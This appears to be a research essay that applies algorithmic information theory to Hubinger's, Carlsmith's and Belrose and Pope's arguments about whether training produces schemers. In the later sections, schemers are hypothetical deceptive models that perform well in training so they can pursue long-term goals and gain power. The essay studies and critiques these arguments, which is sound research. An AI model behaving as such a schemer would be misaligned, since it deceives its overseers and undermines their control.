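Now suppose that inputs can have any length. Levin's proof adds a program's weight to an output's total when the program halts with that output. But if the output is a function with infinitely many inputs, running a program for any finite time can't show that it computes that function, because two programs that agree on the first million inputs may differ on the next one. We therefore never learn for certain that a program belongs in a function's total, so we can't approximate that total from below, as the proof does for strings.

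This does not affect padding, so a simple function still has many programs. The converse, that a function with many programs is simple, is harder to prove, and the most general results about it concern sets of numbers. A machine enumerates a set if it prints exactly the members of the set, in any order and possibly without ever stopping. Functions are a special case, because we can number all pairs of an input and a response and treat a function as a set of these numbers. We can enumerate the set by running a program for the function on all inputs in parallel. If we instead start with a program that enumerates the set, we can compute the response to an input by waiting for the pair with that input to appear. This also works for functions undefined on some inputs.

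Let D(S) be the length of the shortest program that enumerates the set S, and let R(S) be the probability that a random program enumerates it. In 1977, Robert Solovay proved that D(S) is at most about three times -log2 R(S). Nikolai Vereshchagin later reduced the factor to two for finite sets. Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov (2023), in *Enumerating Complexity Revisited*, extended the smaller factor to all sets:

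D(S) ≤ 2 · (-log2 R(S)) + O(log log 1/R(S)).

A set that random programs enumerate with probability 2^(-120) therefore has a program of about 240 bits. Solovay's bound gives 360 bits. For a finite string that random programs output with the same probability, the coding theorem gives 120 bits plus a constant.

The difficulty is that an enumerated set can always grow. A program that has printed 1, 2 and 3 may print 4 a billion steps later, whereas a program that has halted can't change its output. Shekhovtsov and colleagues describe a game that controls the best possible factor. Ants represent random programs, and cats represent the short programs meant to replace them. Each animal sits at the finite set that its program has printed so far and can only move to a larger set. Bob moves the ants. Alice moves the cats and must keep a cat at every set that holds at least a fraction ε of the ants.

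Suppose many ants gather at {1} and a cat joins them. If the ants move to {1, 2}, the cat can follow, but then new ants may arrive at {1}, and the cat can't go back. If it stays at {1}, Alice needs another cat at {1, 2}. Specifying one of k cats takes log2 k bits, so the number of cats she needs determines the length of the short programs. She can win with on the order of 1/ε² cats, which gives the factor of two. She needs more than 1/ε, but nobody knows how many more, so the best factor is between one and two. If it is one, sets behave like strings except for a logarithmic term.

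Until someone settles this, showing that one set is more probable than another requires a much larger difference in complexity. Suppose S has a complexity of 1,000 bits and T has 1,500. Ignoring small terms, S has a probability of at least 2^(-1,000), but the theorem only shows that T has a probability of at most 2^(-750). Nobody has ruled out that T is more probable than S, even though it is 500 bits more complex. The theorem guarantees that S is more probable only if T is more than about twice as complex.

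### Functions that always respond

If a program responds to every input, its responses listed in order form an infinite sequence, which a machine can print symbol by symbol without stopping. Solomonoff's method of prediction uses machines of this kind. Let M(x) be the probability that the output of a random program begins with the string x, and let Km(x) be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Gács proved in 1983 that no constant bounds the difference between -log2 M(x) and Km(x), which disproved a conjecture of Levin's.

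Levin's proof for finite strings fails here because one program adds weight to many strings. A program that prints zeros forever contributes to 0, 00, 000 and so on, so the weights of all strings add up to infinity, and the strings can't all have separate codewords. A string has to share a codeword with some of its continuations, and the procedure that assigns codewords must choose which continuation to follow before all the weight has been counted.

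The difference can't be very large, however. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* bounds it, up to a constant, by the number of bits needed to specify -log2 M(x), rounded to a whole number. If M(x) is 2^(-120), that takes 15 bits in the simple code from the first section. For any string of a million bits, it takes at most about 41.

Sources disagree about how large the difference must sometimes be. *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* infers from Gács's theorem that it reaches log2 n for infinitely many strings, where n is the string's length. This seems too strong for strings of bits, for which Gács's lower bound grew like the inverse Ackermann function, which is practically constant. Adam Day raised that bound in 2011, but only to the order of log log n. Even log2 n is only about 20 for a string of a million bits.

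The upper bound also applies to whole behaviours. Suppose a random program prints a particular infinite sequence with probability 2^(-120). Every initial part of the sequence then has at least this probability, so each part has a program of at most 120 + 15 bits, plus a constant. Only finitely many programs are that short, so at least one of them must print arbitrarily long initial parts, and so prints the whole sequence. In general, a function that always responds and has a weight of 2^(-k) has a program of at most k + 2 log2 k bits, plus a constant.

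So "many implies simple" still holds, almost unchanged, for functions that respond to every input. As far as anyone knows, the factor of two is needed only for functions that may run forever on some inputs. "Simple implies many" holds for both kinds of function.

### Limited running time

The short program from Levin's proof has to run an enormous number of other programs, so it can be far slower than any of those it replaces. It would not be simple under measures of complexity that include running time. Levin's measure Kt(x), which Lu and Oliveira (2022) survey in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and takes the lowest total among programs that output x. For example, a 100-bit program that runs for 2^300 steps has a total of 400, while a 350-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps has a total of 370.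 One can also fix a time limit and look for the shortest program that meets it.

"Simple implies many" still holds if we raise the time limit slightly, since a padded program only has to read its padding and then simulate the original. For the converse, consider a procedure that picks a program at random, runs it up to the time limit and prints whatever it has produced. It prints x with probability δ, the share of programs that print x in time. Researchers call any such random procedure a sampler and have tried to prove that if a fast sampler prints an n-bit string x with probability δ, then x has a fast program of about log2(1/δ) bits.

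#### Programs without coin flips

Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, proved essentially this result, with an extra term of order log n, under an unproven assumption. As Lu and Oliveira state it, the assumption is that some problem solvable in time 2^(O(n)) requires circuits of exponential size at all but finitely many input lengths, even if the circuits can use a solver for certain problems harder than those in NP. Lu and Oliveira think proving the assumption is far beyond current techniques, and they warn that assumptions this strong could be false.

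Some assumption is unavoidable. Hu, Lu and Oliveira showed in *Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds*, a 2026 conference paper, that even very weak coding theorems for Kt are equivalent to EXP ≠ BPP, the statement that some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast randomised algorithm. This statement is widely believed but unproved.

One of these weak theorems concerns an n-bit string x that a fast sampler prints almost every time. It guarantees only that, for infinitely many n, Kt(x) is below n by more than any multiple of log n. Even this requires EXP ≠ BPP. Brute force can find the first n-bit string whose Kt complexity is at least n in exponential time. If EXP equalled BPP, a fast randomised algorithm could also find that string and would print it almost every time, so the string would be extremely probable without being simple.

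#### Programs that flip coins

We can prove more if the short program may also flip coins, as long as it prints x with a probability of at least 2/3. Lu and Oliveira first proved that for some such program, the length plus the logarithm of the running time is at most a constant multiple of log2(1/δ), plus a term of order log n. *Optimal Coding Theorems in Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu, Oliveira and Zimand, 2022) reduced the multiple to two, apart from small terms.

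The decoder runs the sampler about 1/δ times to produce a list that very probably contains x. The description of x is a fingerprint of about log2(1/δ) bits that distinguishes x from the other strings on the list. If δ is 2^(-120), the fingerprint has about 120 bits, so the program is short, but 2^120 runs make it much too slow to run. Adding log2 of the number of runs to the fingerprint's length gives a total of about 240.

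With their method, a fast algorithm can also compute the fingerprint from x, the sampler's code and δ. If cryptography is as strong as some researchers suppose, no method that allows this can do much better. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed of s bits into a long string that looks random to any algorithm without enough time. There are up to 2^s such strings, so a typical description needs about s bits. If the total cost were well below 2s, decoding would take far fewer than 2^s steps. One could then recognise the generator's outputs by compressing a string and checking that the description decodes correctly, because truly random strings almost never have such short descriptions. Lu and colleagues assume that, for some generators, no such attack is substantially faster than trying all the seeds. Under that assumption, the factor of two is the best possible.

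That limit applies only when a fast algorithm has to find the description. They show, under a different unproven assumption, that a description with a complexity of about log2(1/δ) always exists.

#### Shared coin flips and one-way functions

If the encoder and decoder share a random string, the encoder can describe x with the right number of bits and the decoder can recover it quickly, without any other assumption. The shared string can specify a rule that turns each number from 1 to about 4/δ into a sequence of coin flips for the sampler. A fraction δ of all such sequences makes the sampler print x, so with most rules at least one of the numbers leads to x. Writing down that number takes about log2(1/δ) + 2 bits, and decoding it takes a single run of the sampler.

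But the number depends on the shared string, so this doesn't give x a short program of its own. Antunes and Fortnow's assumption makes such a program possible, since it lets us replace the shared string with one generated from a short seed, which the program can include.

It is still unknown whether every fast sampler has such a coding theorem for a single fast program that uses its own coin flips. In *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima (2024) called this a common bottleneck in the field. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) still reported no optimal theorem of this kind.

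Hirahara and colleagues settled a version of the time-limited coding theorem in which the program receives another string y as data. This version holds for most pairs of strings, at infinitely many lengths, if and only if one-way functions do not exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them. Suppose f is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. Pick x at random and let y be f(x). Given y, the probability of x is 1, so the theorem would provide a fast program of about log n bits that recovers x from y. There are few programs that short, so one could quickly try them all and invert f. Vitányi showed that without time limits, the coding theorem holds with extra data, because a program can then search through every possible x.

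Samplers that run on quantum computers have no sequence of coin flips to fix in advance. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) gives optimal-length descriptions for them, but decoding takes about the square root of 1/δ steps, or 2^60 if δ is 2^(-120). Whether polynomial time is enough is still a matter of conjecture.

When running time is limited, an output produced by many fast programs is not known to always have a program that is both short and fast. Guaranteeing such a program requires an unproven assumption, randomness from outside the program, or a much longer running time.

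### The speed prior

An alternative to a time limit is to give slow programs less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior does this, and *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) compares it with a variant called S_Kt. In S_Kt, a program of l bits that prints x in t steps has a weight of 2^(-l)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit of length does. This would matter for schemers if deception takes extra computation, as some researchers claim.

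The first section's program for a million binary digits of pi is so slow that it loses about a million bits of weight under S_Kt, which makes it no better than a program that contains all the digits. The digits are still fairly probable because faster methods exist, and one that takes 2^40 steps loses only 40 bits.

Schmidhuber's version runs programs in phases. In phase i, every program of l bits runs for 2^(i-l) steps, and the phase as a whole has weight 2^(-i). A program that needs t steps first finishes in phase l + log2 t, where it contributes 2^(-l) · 2^(-l)/t, or 4^(-l)/t. Later phases at most double this contribution. Length therefore enters Schmidhuber's prior twice, as in the 4^(-length) weighting discussed earlier, but enters S_Kt only once.

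Neither version changes the number of programs, but both can reverse the advantage that padding gives to a simple output. Suppose x has a 100-bit program that runs for 2^50 steps, and y has a 120-bit program that runs for 2^20. When both programs are padded to 1,000 bits, x has 2^20 times as many copies as y. Reading the padding adds fewer than a thousand steps, which is negligible. But under S_Kt, each copy for x has 2^30 times less weight than a copy for y because it runs 2^30 times longer, so y's total weight is 2^10 times greater than x's.

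The speed prior also avoids the halting problem. After T steps, all the programs that are still running can together add at most 1/T to the total under S_Kt, so we can stop once 1/T is small enough. The 2016 paper shows that Schmidhuber's prior is computable in exponential time, and that S_Kt is computable in doubly exponential time but not in polynomial time. It also shows that if the data come from a distribution computable in polynomial time, a predictor based on S_Kt has an error bound only a logarithmic factor worse than Solomonoff's.

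"Simple implies many" still holds if "simple" means that an output has a program that is both short and fast. For the converse, "many implies simple", suppose x has a total weight of 2^(-120) under S_Kt, and most of it comes from programs that run for about 2^20 steps. A random program then prints x within that time with a probability of about 2^(-100). The fingerprint method gives x a description of about 100 bits, which takes 2^100 runs of 2^20 steps each, or 2^120 steps in total, to decode. The length plus the base-2 logarithm of the running time is then 100 + 120 = 220 bits. Similar reasoning for other running times suggests that an output with a weight of 2^(-k) has a randomised program for which this sum is at most about 2k, so "many implies simple" still holds, but with a factor of up to two.

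## Counting programs for a class of behaviours

"Schemer" describes a class of behaviours. To compare schemers with other models by counting programs, we need the class weight, which is the total algorithmic probability of all the outputs in a class. The class weight is at least the weight of the heaviest member, and it can be far greater if the class has many members. The coding theorem limits the weight of each complex output, but a class of only complex outputs could apparently still outweigh a simple output.

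### Memorising and learning a rule

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope count functions to show how such arguments can go wrong. They use the four-digit addition network described earlier, which was trained on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Since there are 19,999 possible sums, about 1.10 · 10^430,100,828 functions assign a sum to every problem. About 2.75 · 10^430,096,561 of them are right on all 992 training problems. Of these, about one in 10^185,000,000 is right on more than half of the other problems. If all the functions that fit the training data were equally likely, the network would almost certainly have memorised its 992 answers and failed on almost all the others.

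In fact, networks trained on this task generalise to new problems. The function count also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can express more functions, but wider networks usually generalise better. Networks can represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new data, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why networks generalise well. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training data and did no better than chance on new data.

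Hubinger objected that functions are the wrong things to count. As an exercise, he asked readers to find the faulty step in an argument that a model fitted to points on a line will memorise the points. He accepts the step from "more ways" to "more probable", but rejects the premise that there is only one way to implement a line, because adding comments or other useless bits to the simplest program for a line gives more programs for the same line.

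The earlier comparison of a 100-bit program with a 200-bit design that has 50 free bits applies here. The 100-bit program computes the line, while the 200-bit design stores the points and uses its free bits for new points. The table counts the functions and then the 1,000-bit programs, ignoring the few bits needed to mark the padding.

| | Line | Memorising |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 2^50 |
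| Programs for each function | 2^900 | 2^750 |
| Programs in total | 2^900 | 2^800 |

If we count programs, the line is again ahead by a factor of 2^100, however many free bits there are. With 500 free bits there would be 2^500 memorising functions, but each would have only 2^300 programs, so the total would still be 2^800. Each extra free bit doubles the number of functions in the class and halves the number of programs for each one, so the class weight depends only on the 200 fixed bits and is about 2^(-200).

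For the addition problems, we can compare the weights without knowing what the memorising programs look like. Suppose the 992 training problems are a random selection. A function that is right on at most half of all problems then fits all 992 with a probability of at most 2^(-992). So however we distribute the weight among functions, the functions of this kind that fit the training data have a total weight of at most 2^(-992), on average over the possible selections. If a program for addition takes 500 bits, addition has a weight of at least 2^(-500), which is 2^492 times that bound. If we count functions instead of programs, addition is just one table among all the others and has a weight of only about 2^(-1,430,000,000), which is why the memorising functions outweigh it in that count.

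The same reasoning doesn't work against schemers, since they can fit the training data however much of it there is.

### Hubinger's model of goals

Hubinger argues that the kind of counting that favours the line over memorising can also favour schemers. He divides a model into a world model, a search procedure and an objective that the search pursues. He admits that this division isn't very realistic. He assumes that the world model and the search procedure take the same number of bits in deceptive and non-deceptive models, so they cancel out of the comparison.

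That leaves the objective. Hubinger would usually argue that the simplest objective that leads to deception is simpler than the simplest aligned one, but he regards this as a simplicity argument. To isolate the effect of counting, he grants the opposite and uses three numbers:

- a, the length in bits of the simplest aligned objective;
- l, the number of bits needed to make an objective a long-term one;
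- b, the number of further bits needed to specify a particular long-term objective.

In his model, any long-term objective is enough for deception. He assumes that a is greater than l but less than l + b.

Let a be 60, l be 40 and b be 30. Each deceptive objective then takes 70 bits and has weight 2^(-70), while the aligned objective takes 60 bits and has weight 2^(-60). The aligned objective is about a thousand times as probable as any single deceptive one. But there are 2^30 deceptive objectives, with total weight 2^(-40), so the deceptive class outweighs the aligned objective by a factor of 2^20.

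As with memorising, the number of free bits doesn't affect the total weight of the class. If b were 3,000, there would be 2^3,000 deceptive objectives instead of about a billion, but their total weight would still be 2^(-40). So the variety of goals that could motivate a schemer adds no weight. The class is heavy because requiring some long-term objective takes only 40 bits, 20 fewer than specifying the aligned one.

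One commenter objected that the model allows only one objective that does well in training without being long-term, when there could be many, such as objectives that correlate almost perfectly with reward. Some of these might be neither exactly aligned nor deceptive. Hubinger agreed and said he had chosen the simplest version to show that the argument was sound and consistent with how networks generalise. In the example, 1,024 non-deceptive objectives of 60 bits each would reduce the deceptive class's lead to a factor of 2^10, and about a million would eliminate it. If the non-deceptive objectives also consisted of 40 fixed bits followed by free ones, the two classes would have equal weight.

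The conclusion therefore depends on how l compares with the corresponding figure for all non-deceptive objectives. Hubinger estimates neither, although he thinks a is probably greater even than l + b. If so, each deceptive objective would be simpler than the aligned one, and counting them would be unnecessary.

### Whether counting can beat simplicity

Another commenter in the same discussion called the counting argument and the simplicity argument two sides of the same coin. A list of goals that starts with "The goal is aardvark" and "The goal is abacus" is much longer than a list that contains only "The goal is helpfulness". The text "The goal is" is also shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and if a program stops there, whatever bits follow in the computer's memory can serve as the goal.

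In Hubinger's model the two arguments agree in this sense, because the class weight is 2^(-l), where l is the length of the part that all deceptive objectives share. But that shared part, "The goal is", is an incomplete program that doesn't specify any behaviour, and in the example every way of completing it gives a longer program than the aligned one. So it still seems that a class can outweigh an alternative that is simpler than any of its members, just because the class has many members.

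On a universal machine, however, some ways of filling the gap have much shorter descriptions than others. A program can contain the 40 shared bits, the number 30 and an instruction to fill that many places with zeros. The number takes 11 bits in the simple code from the first section, so the resulting deceptive objective has a complexity of at most 51 bits plus the length of the instruction. In general, the simplest deceptive objective has a complexity of at most about l + 2 log2 b bits plus a constant.

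With numbers this small, the constant determines which objective is simpler. If the instruction takes fewer than 9 bits, the simplest deceptive objective is simpler than the aligned one, but if it takes 50 bits, filling the gap with zeros saves nothing. If all three numbers are a thousand times larger, so that a is 60,000, l is 40,000 and b is 30,000, the simplest deceptive objective takes at most 40,031 bits plus the instruction. That is almost 20,000 bits fewer than the aligned one, unless the instruction is itself thousands of bits long.

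In Hubinger's case, every deceptive objective is more complex than the aligned one, but the deceptive class as a whole is heavier. On a universal machine, this can therefore occur only if a exceeds l by at most a constant plus a term that grows with the logarithm of b. If the deceptive class has a larger lead than that, its simplest member is also simpler than the aligned objective, and a simplicity argument would lead to the same conclusion.

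This calculation relies on Hubinger's assumption that any filling, including all zeros, gives a long-term objective. If only one filling in a thousand works, the class weight falls by a factor of a thousand, or about ten bits. If a short algorithm can recognise the fillings that work, a program can try fillings in order and use the first one that works, so the simplest objective is still about as long as the shared part. Without such an algorithm, a simple member is harder to find.

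### A heavy class without simple members

In some cases, a class has a large weight simply because it has many members. *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin, 2012) gives the example of all n-bit strings whose complexity is close to n. Take the 1,000-bit strings with a complexity of at least 990. Fewer than 2^990 strings have shorter programs, so the class contains more than 99.9% of all 1,000-bit strings. A program can specify the number 1,000 in 21 bits and then copy the next 1,000 bits of the tape. If those bits are random, the program nearly always prints a member of the class, so the class weight is about 2^(-21), up to a constant factor. Yet by the coding theorem, each member has a weight of at most about 2^(-990).

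Filling a gap with zeros doesn't work here, because a string of zeros is too simple to belong to the class. We also can't search for a filling that works, because no algorithm can recognise the members. If one could, a short program could use it to print the first member, which would then be too simple to be a member, as in the proof that no algorithm computes K.

For the same reason, we can't produce such a class by removing simple strings with a practical test. Suppose we discard every 1,000-bit string that a compression program such as gzip can shorten. The first remaining string still has a short description, which consists of the compression program and an instruction to find the first 1,000-bit string it can't shorten.

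### The Epstein-Levin theorem

Epstein and Levin (2011), in *Sets Have Simple Members*, prove that all heavy classes without simple members have something in common with this example. They were concerned with Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the observations. The simplest explanations each have the highest algorithmic probability, but the complicated ones might together be so much more probable that the simplest are still unlikely to be true.

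Let D be a finite set of strings and m(D) its class weight. Let H be the halting sequence, an infinite sequence of bits that records which programs halt. The information that D has about H is

I(D:H) = K(D) - K(D|H),

the number of bits by which access to H would shorten the shortest description of D. The theorem states that D has a member x with

K(x) ≤ -log2 m(D) + I(D:H),

apart from an error that grows only with the logarithm of the right-hand side. So if a set has a weight of 2^(-40,000) and little information about H, it has a member with a complexity of not much more than 40,000 bits.

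The set of complex 1,000-bit strings is an exception because it contains a lot of information about H. A machine with access to H could easily list the strings, since it could find out which shorter programs halt and run them. Without H, describing the set takes hundreds more bits.

Epstein and Levin call such sets "exotic" and maintain that there is no way to generate one. This claim is partly about the physical world, since it extends to information the Church-Turing thesis that no physical process can compute what Turing machines cannot. We can still generate a set of complex strings. Ten strings of 1,000 coin flips each would almost certainly be complex, but the set would also have a tiny weight, so it would not be an exception to the theorem.

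#### An explicit bound

Muchnik and colleagues state the theorem in a form that doesn't mention the halting sequence. They call a finite set X stochastic if it is a typical outcome of a simple random process. More precisely, X is α-β-stochastic if there is a probability distribution P over a finite collection of finite sets, with rational probabilities, such that

- K(P) ≤ α, so P has a short description;
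- -log2 P(X) - K(X|P) ≤ β, so X has no description, given P, that is much shorter than its probability would suggest.

If X is α-β-stochastic and its weight is greater than 2^(-k), then it has a member x with

K(x) ≤ k + K(k) + log2 K(k) + α + O(log β) + O(1).

Epstein (2019), in *On the Algorithmic Probability of Sets*, connects the two forms by showing that any set that is far from stochastic must contain a lot of information about H. *Derandomization under Different Resource Constraints* (2022) gives a newer proof, with a bound of k + K(k) + 2 log2 K(k) + α + 2 log2 β plus a constant. In Hubinger's model, the terms added to k matter when k is small. For k = 40, K(k) is at most about 13 and twice its logarithm is about 7, so the bound is already about 60 before we add the α and β terms and the constant. The theorem therefore can't show that a deceptive class with a weight of 2^(-40) has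 a member simpler than an aligned objective of 60 bits. For k = 40,000, the same two terms add about 43 bits, which is negligible next to a lead of 20,000.

#### Why the theorem holds

Muchnik and colleagues prove the theorem with a game. Alice gives weight to strings, a little at a time, up to a total of 1. Her moves represent a computer that gradually finds the programs for each string. Bob may mark only a limited number of strings, and he wants nearly every set that reaches a weight of 2^(-k) to contain a marked one.

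Bob can do this by marking strings at random. Whenever Alice adds weight ε to a string, he marks it with probability c · 2^k · ε, where c is a number he chooses in advance. On average, he marks at most c · 2^k strings. If a set reaches weight 2^(-k), the probability that it contains no marked string is at most e^(-c). If k is 40 and c is 20, Bob marks at most about 2^44 strings on average, and he misses any given set of this weight at most about twice in a billion games.

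The game is essentially finite and both players can see every move, so one of them has a strategy that always wins. It can't be Alice, because Bob's random play has a chance of beating any strategy of hers. Bob therefore has a winning strategy that doesn't depend on chance, and a computer can find it. This gives each marked string a short program, which plays the game and picks out the string by its place among the marked ones. In the example, specifying the place takes about 44 bits, and the program also needs a description of the game, including P.

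Bob's strategy can still miss some heavy sets, but P gives these sets a very small total probability. They are therefore atypical of P, and the theorem applies only to typical sets. The limited number of marks makes the member simple, just as the limited number of places in a list did in the proof of the coding theorem.

#### Fitting labelled examples

Epstein applies related methods to a problem in learning. Suppose we have a finite number of examples, each labelled yes or no, and we want a program that agrees with all the labels and gives an answer for every other case. Unless the labels contain a lot of information about H, there is such a program with as many bits as there are examples, apart from smaller terms.

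For 992 examples, this gives a program of about 992 bits. A table of the examples would be much longer, because it would have to specify the cases as well as the labels. The shorter program exists because a function that answers yes or no at random agrees with all 992 labels with probability 2^(-992). The functions that fit the labels therefore have a total probability of at least about 2^(-992), and a class with that much probability contains a function with a program of about 992 bits. That program may be a pseudorandom function whose settings happen to produce the right answers on the examples, and it may be useless for anything else.

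### Applying the theorem to schemers

Epstein and Levin do not discuss AI systems, so any application of their theorem to schemers is an inference. Suppose the possible behaviours are finite tables of responses, and we divide them into schemers and other models. A class always has at least the weight of its simplest member. If the class has little information about H, the theorem implies that the logarithm of its weight differs from that of its simplest member's weight only by small terms. When this holds for both classes, comparing their weights gives the same result as comparing the simplest schemer with the simplest other model, provided the difference is larger than the small terms.

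One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticised Hubinger for a talk in which he estimated the size of each class from the complexity of its simplest member. Another replied that this was equivalent to a well-known approximation in algorithmic information theory, but might be too inaccurate for real neural networks. The coding theorem supports the approximation if "size" means class weight, but not if it means the number of different behaviours, which can change enormously without affecting the weight, as b did in Hubinger's model.

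The theorem allows a large exception only if the class of schemers is exotic. This seems unlikely if the class is defined only by what a model does on a finite set of inputs, because an algorithm could then check any table against the definition. A long definition full of arbitrary details would not make the class exotic, since such details generally contain very little information about which programs halt. However, whether a model is a schemer depends partly on its goals. Belrose and Pope argue in a footnote that a system's goal can't change without its behaviour changing in some possible situation. If they are right, a table that covers all the relevant situations is enough to identify a schemer. For models with unlimited inputs, Epstein has a version of the theorem that covers classes in which a finite part of the behaviour determines whether a model belongs.

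The inference can fail in more ordinary ways, such as when the classes differ by only a few dozen bits, as in the example with 60, 40 and 30. The constants and logarithmic terms could then easily exceed the difference, and the constants also depend on the choice of universal machine.

The inference also requires a language that can describe some fillings briefly. Suppose that an objective must consist of a 40-bit heading followed by exactly 30 bits written out in full, because the language has no loops, abbreviations or other means of generating them. A filling of zeros then takes as many bits as any other, so every deceptive objective takes 70 bits. The deceptive class still has a weight of 2^(-40), and it outweighs the aligned objective only because it has so many members. This remains true if the three numbers are a thousand times larger. Such a language is not universal, so neither the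 coding theorem nor the Epstein-Levin theorem applies to it. Hubinger's example is therefore consistent, but it requires a more limited language than the universal machine he uses to explain why networks don't memorise.

Limited running time causes a further problem, because the short program in the proof has to play out the whole game, which can take far longer than running any of the programs that gave the class its weight. Epstein and Levin note that versions of such results with limited memory are usually straightforward, but versions with limited time often are not, because one-way functions are hard to invert. Filling the gap with zeros takes almost no time, so it avoids the difficulty if every long-term objective works. But if only a few scattered fillings work, a class of fast schemers could be heavy even though its only simple members are too slow to run.

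## What program counting does to the argument that schemers are numerous

People who argue that schemers are numerous usually point to the variety of goals a schemer could have, but on a universal machine this variety adds little to the class weight. Whether that undermines the argument depends on what they are counting, which they often haven't specified.

### Carlsmith's counting and simplicity arguments

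Carlsmith compares four kinds of model that would get high reward in training. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of activity that each reward covers. The first kind wants to collect coins during the episode. The second wants something that nearly always coincides with that, and the third wants the reward itself. The fourth is a schemer, which wants something beyond the episode and collects coins because performing well now will help it gain power later. The first three need fairly specific goals, but a schemer could want almost anything in the long term. In this sense there are "more" schemers that do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

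Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he doubts its last step. The step works if training is equally likely to produce each model, or if we know so little about what training favours that we should treat them all as equally likely. But schemers as a group differ from other models, and training may favour or disfavour the whole group.

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so without some further account of why training won't select one, we should take the possibility seriously. The number of goals still matters here, since Carlsmith wouldn't make the same argument for a model that plays along in training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises. He admits the argument is unprincipled and informal, and he suspects it may move him partly because people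 around him already take scheming seriously.

Carlsmith doesn't settle what to count in either version, since he leaves the measure over goals unspecified. He adds that a network on a real computer has finitely many possible settings, so they could literally be counted, but he doesn't attempt this.

Carlsmith treats the simplicity argument separately from the counting argument. Because so many goals can motivate scheming, training may find a very simple one. "Simple" could mean that a short program can reproduce the model's algorithm, or that the network needs few parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, to encode it. He often uses the second sense because it doesn't require choosing a programming language. He sets aside what he calls trivial simplicity, where a hypothesis counts as simple just because its prior probability is high. If schemers have most of the probability,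 the hypothesis that training produces a schemer is trivially simple, but he warns against concluding that any individual schemer has a simple algorithm. He thinks the counting argument is strongest without any claim about a bias towards simplicity.

If we count programs, the argument that schemers are numerous needs further support, because the total weight of schemers then depends on how simple the simplest schemer is.

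### From many schemers to one simple schemer

The counting argument turns into a simplicity argument in four steps, each of which needs a premise.

1. Count programs. "There are more schemers" then means that schemers have a greater class weight than all the other models that do well in training. The premise is that training produces behaviours roughly in proportion to their algorithmic probability on some universal machine. Otherwise the count tells us nothing about training.
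2. By the coding theorem, the complexity of each behaviour fixes its weight, up to a constant factor. The premises are that each model responds to every possible input and that running time doesn't matter. If we count complete programs of a given length instead of using weights, the machine must also allow padding.
3. By the Epstein-Levin theorem, the weight of each class is close to that of its simplest member. The premise is that neither class is exotic, meaning that neither contains much information about which programs halt.
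4. So if schemers are more numerous, the simplest schemer is simpler than every other model that does well in training. The premise is that the difference is larger than the errors in the earlier steps.

Suppose those errors are at most 100 bits for each class, the simplest schemer has a complexity of 1,000,000 bits, and the simplest alternative has a complexity of 1,000,500 bits. Schemers then have between 2^400 and 2^600 times the weight of the alternatives. If the difference in complexity were only 50 bits, the ratio could be anywhere from 2^(-50) to 2^150, and we couldn't tell which class had more weight.

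Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, so that a uniform choice would almost certainly give a schemer. He suggests that this may not matter much. If each step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, can halve the space of goals, then 100 extra steps are enough to overcome the imbalance, and that isn't many in a very large training run. Counting programs can remove the imbalance before training starts. If the schemer-like goals differ only in 100 free bits, their number adds nothing to their combined weight. The comparison then depends on whether the part they share is shorter than the description of the alternative, which is a question about simplicity.

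The two arguments therefore aren't separate evidence. Suppose someone favours schemers by a factor of 2^400 because the simplest one is so simple, then raises the odds again because there are many of them. The second adjustment counts the same programs again, which repeats the mistake of weighting programs by 4^(-length). The number of schemers can matter separately only within the margin of error, as in Hubinger's model with objectives of 60 and 70 bits.

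None of this refutes the case for scheming. Anyone who thinks the simplest schemer is simpler than the alternatives can keep the conclusion, but has to argue for that claim directly. Showing that an aligned model would be complicated isn't enough, because the alternatives include misaligned models that don't scheme. Carlsmith similarly points out that the goal developers reward could be as simple as getting gold coins during the episode, even if human values are very complicated.

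One can also reject the first step and count something other than programs, but then one has to explain why training would follow that count. The most obvious alternative, counting functions, wrongly predicts that networks memorise their training data.

### What earlier arguments counted

Carlsmith's argument draws partly on Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* In the talk's analogy, God looks for people who will follow the Bible. A Christ wants what God wants. A Luther wants to follow the Bible and studies it to learn what it requires. A Pascal has interests of his own and follows the Bible to stay out of hell. Hubinger says there is essentially one Christ, more Luthers because one can point to the Bible in several equivalent ways, and a huge number of Pascals because a Pascal can care about anything. He infers that it probably takes fewer bits to specify a Pascal than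 a Christ or a Luther.

He then offers a slightly more concrete version, which he calls essentially the same argument. It compares the simplest objective of each kind, which he says approximates the whole class quite well under a simplicity prior. So the talk already treats counting and simplicity as two ways of estimating one quantity. Carlsmith reads it this way too, but he doesn't assume that gradient descent selects models in proportion to their simplicity.

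The talk doesn't make clear whether the things counted are goals, functions, programs or settings of a network's parameters. This led to a long dispute in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay that attacks a count of functions. Hubinger said the arguments he likes "always have been about parameterizations rather than functions". His reply to the essay used infinite bit strings, but he said he generally uses whatever realistic prior he can reason about, such as one that limits total computation.

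Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had commented on a draft of the essay, didn't see how the earlier argument could have been about parameters. Many settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour, so there can't be "only one" aligned model in that sense. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level in a talk. Turner also pointed out that the talk never mentions Turing machines or bit strings, and asked how anyone could have known about the version Hubinger was now defending.

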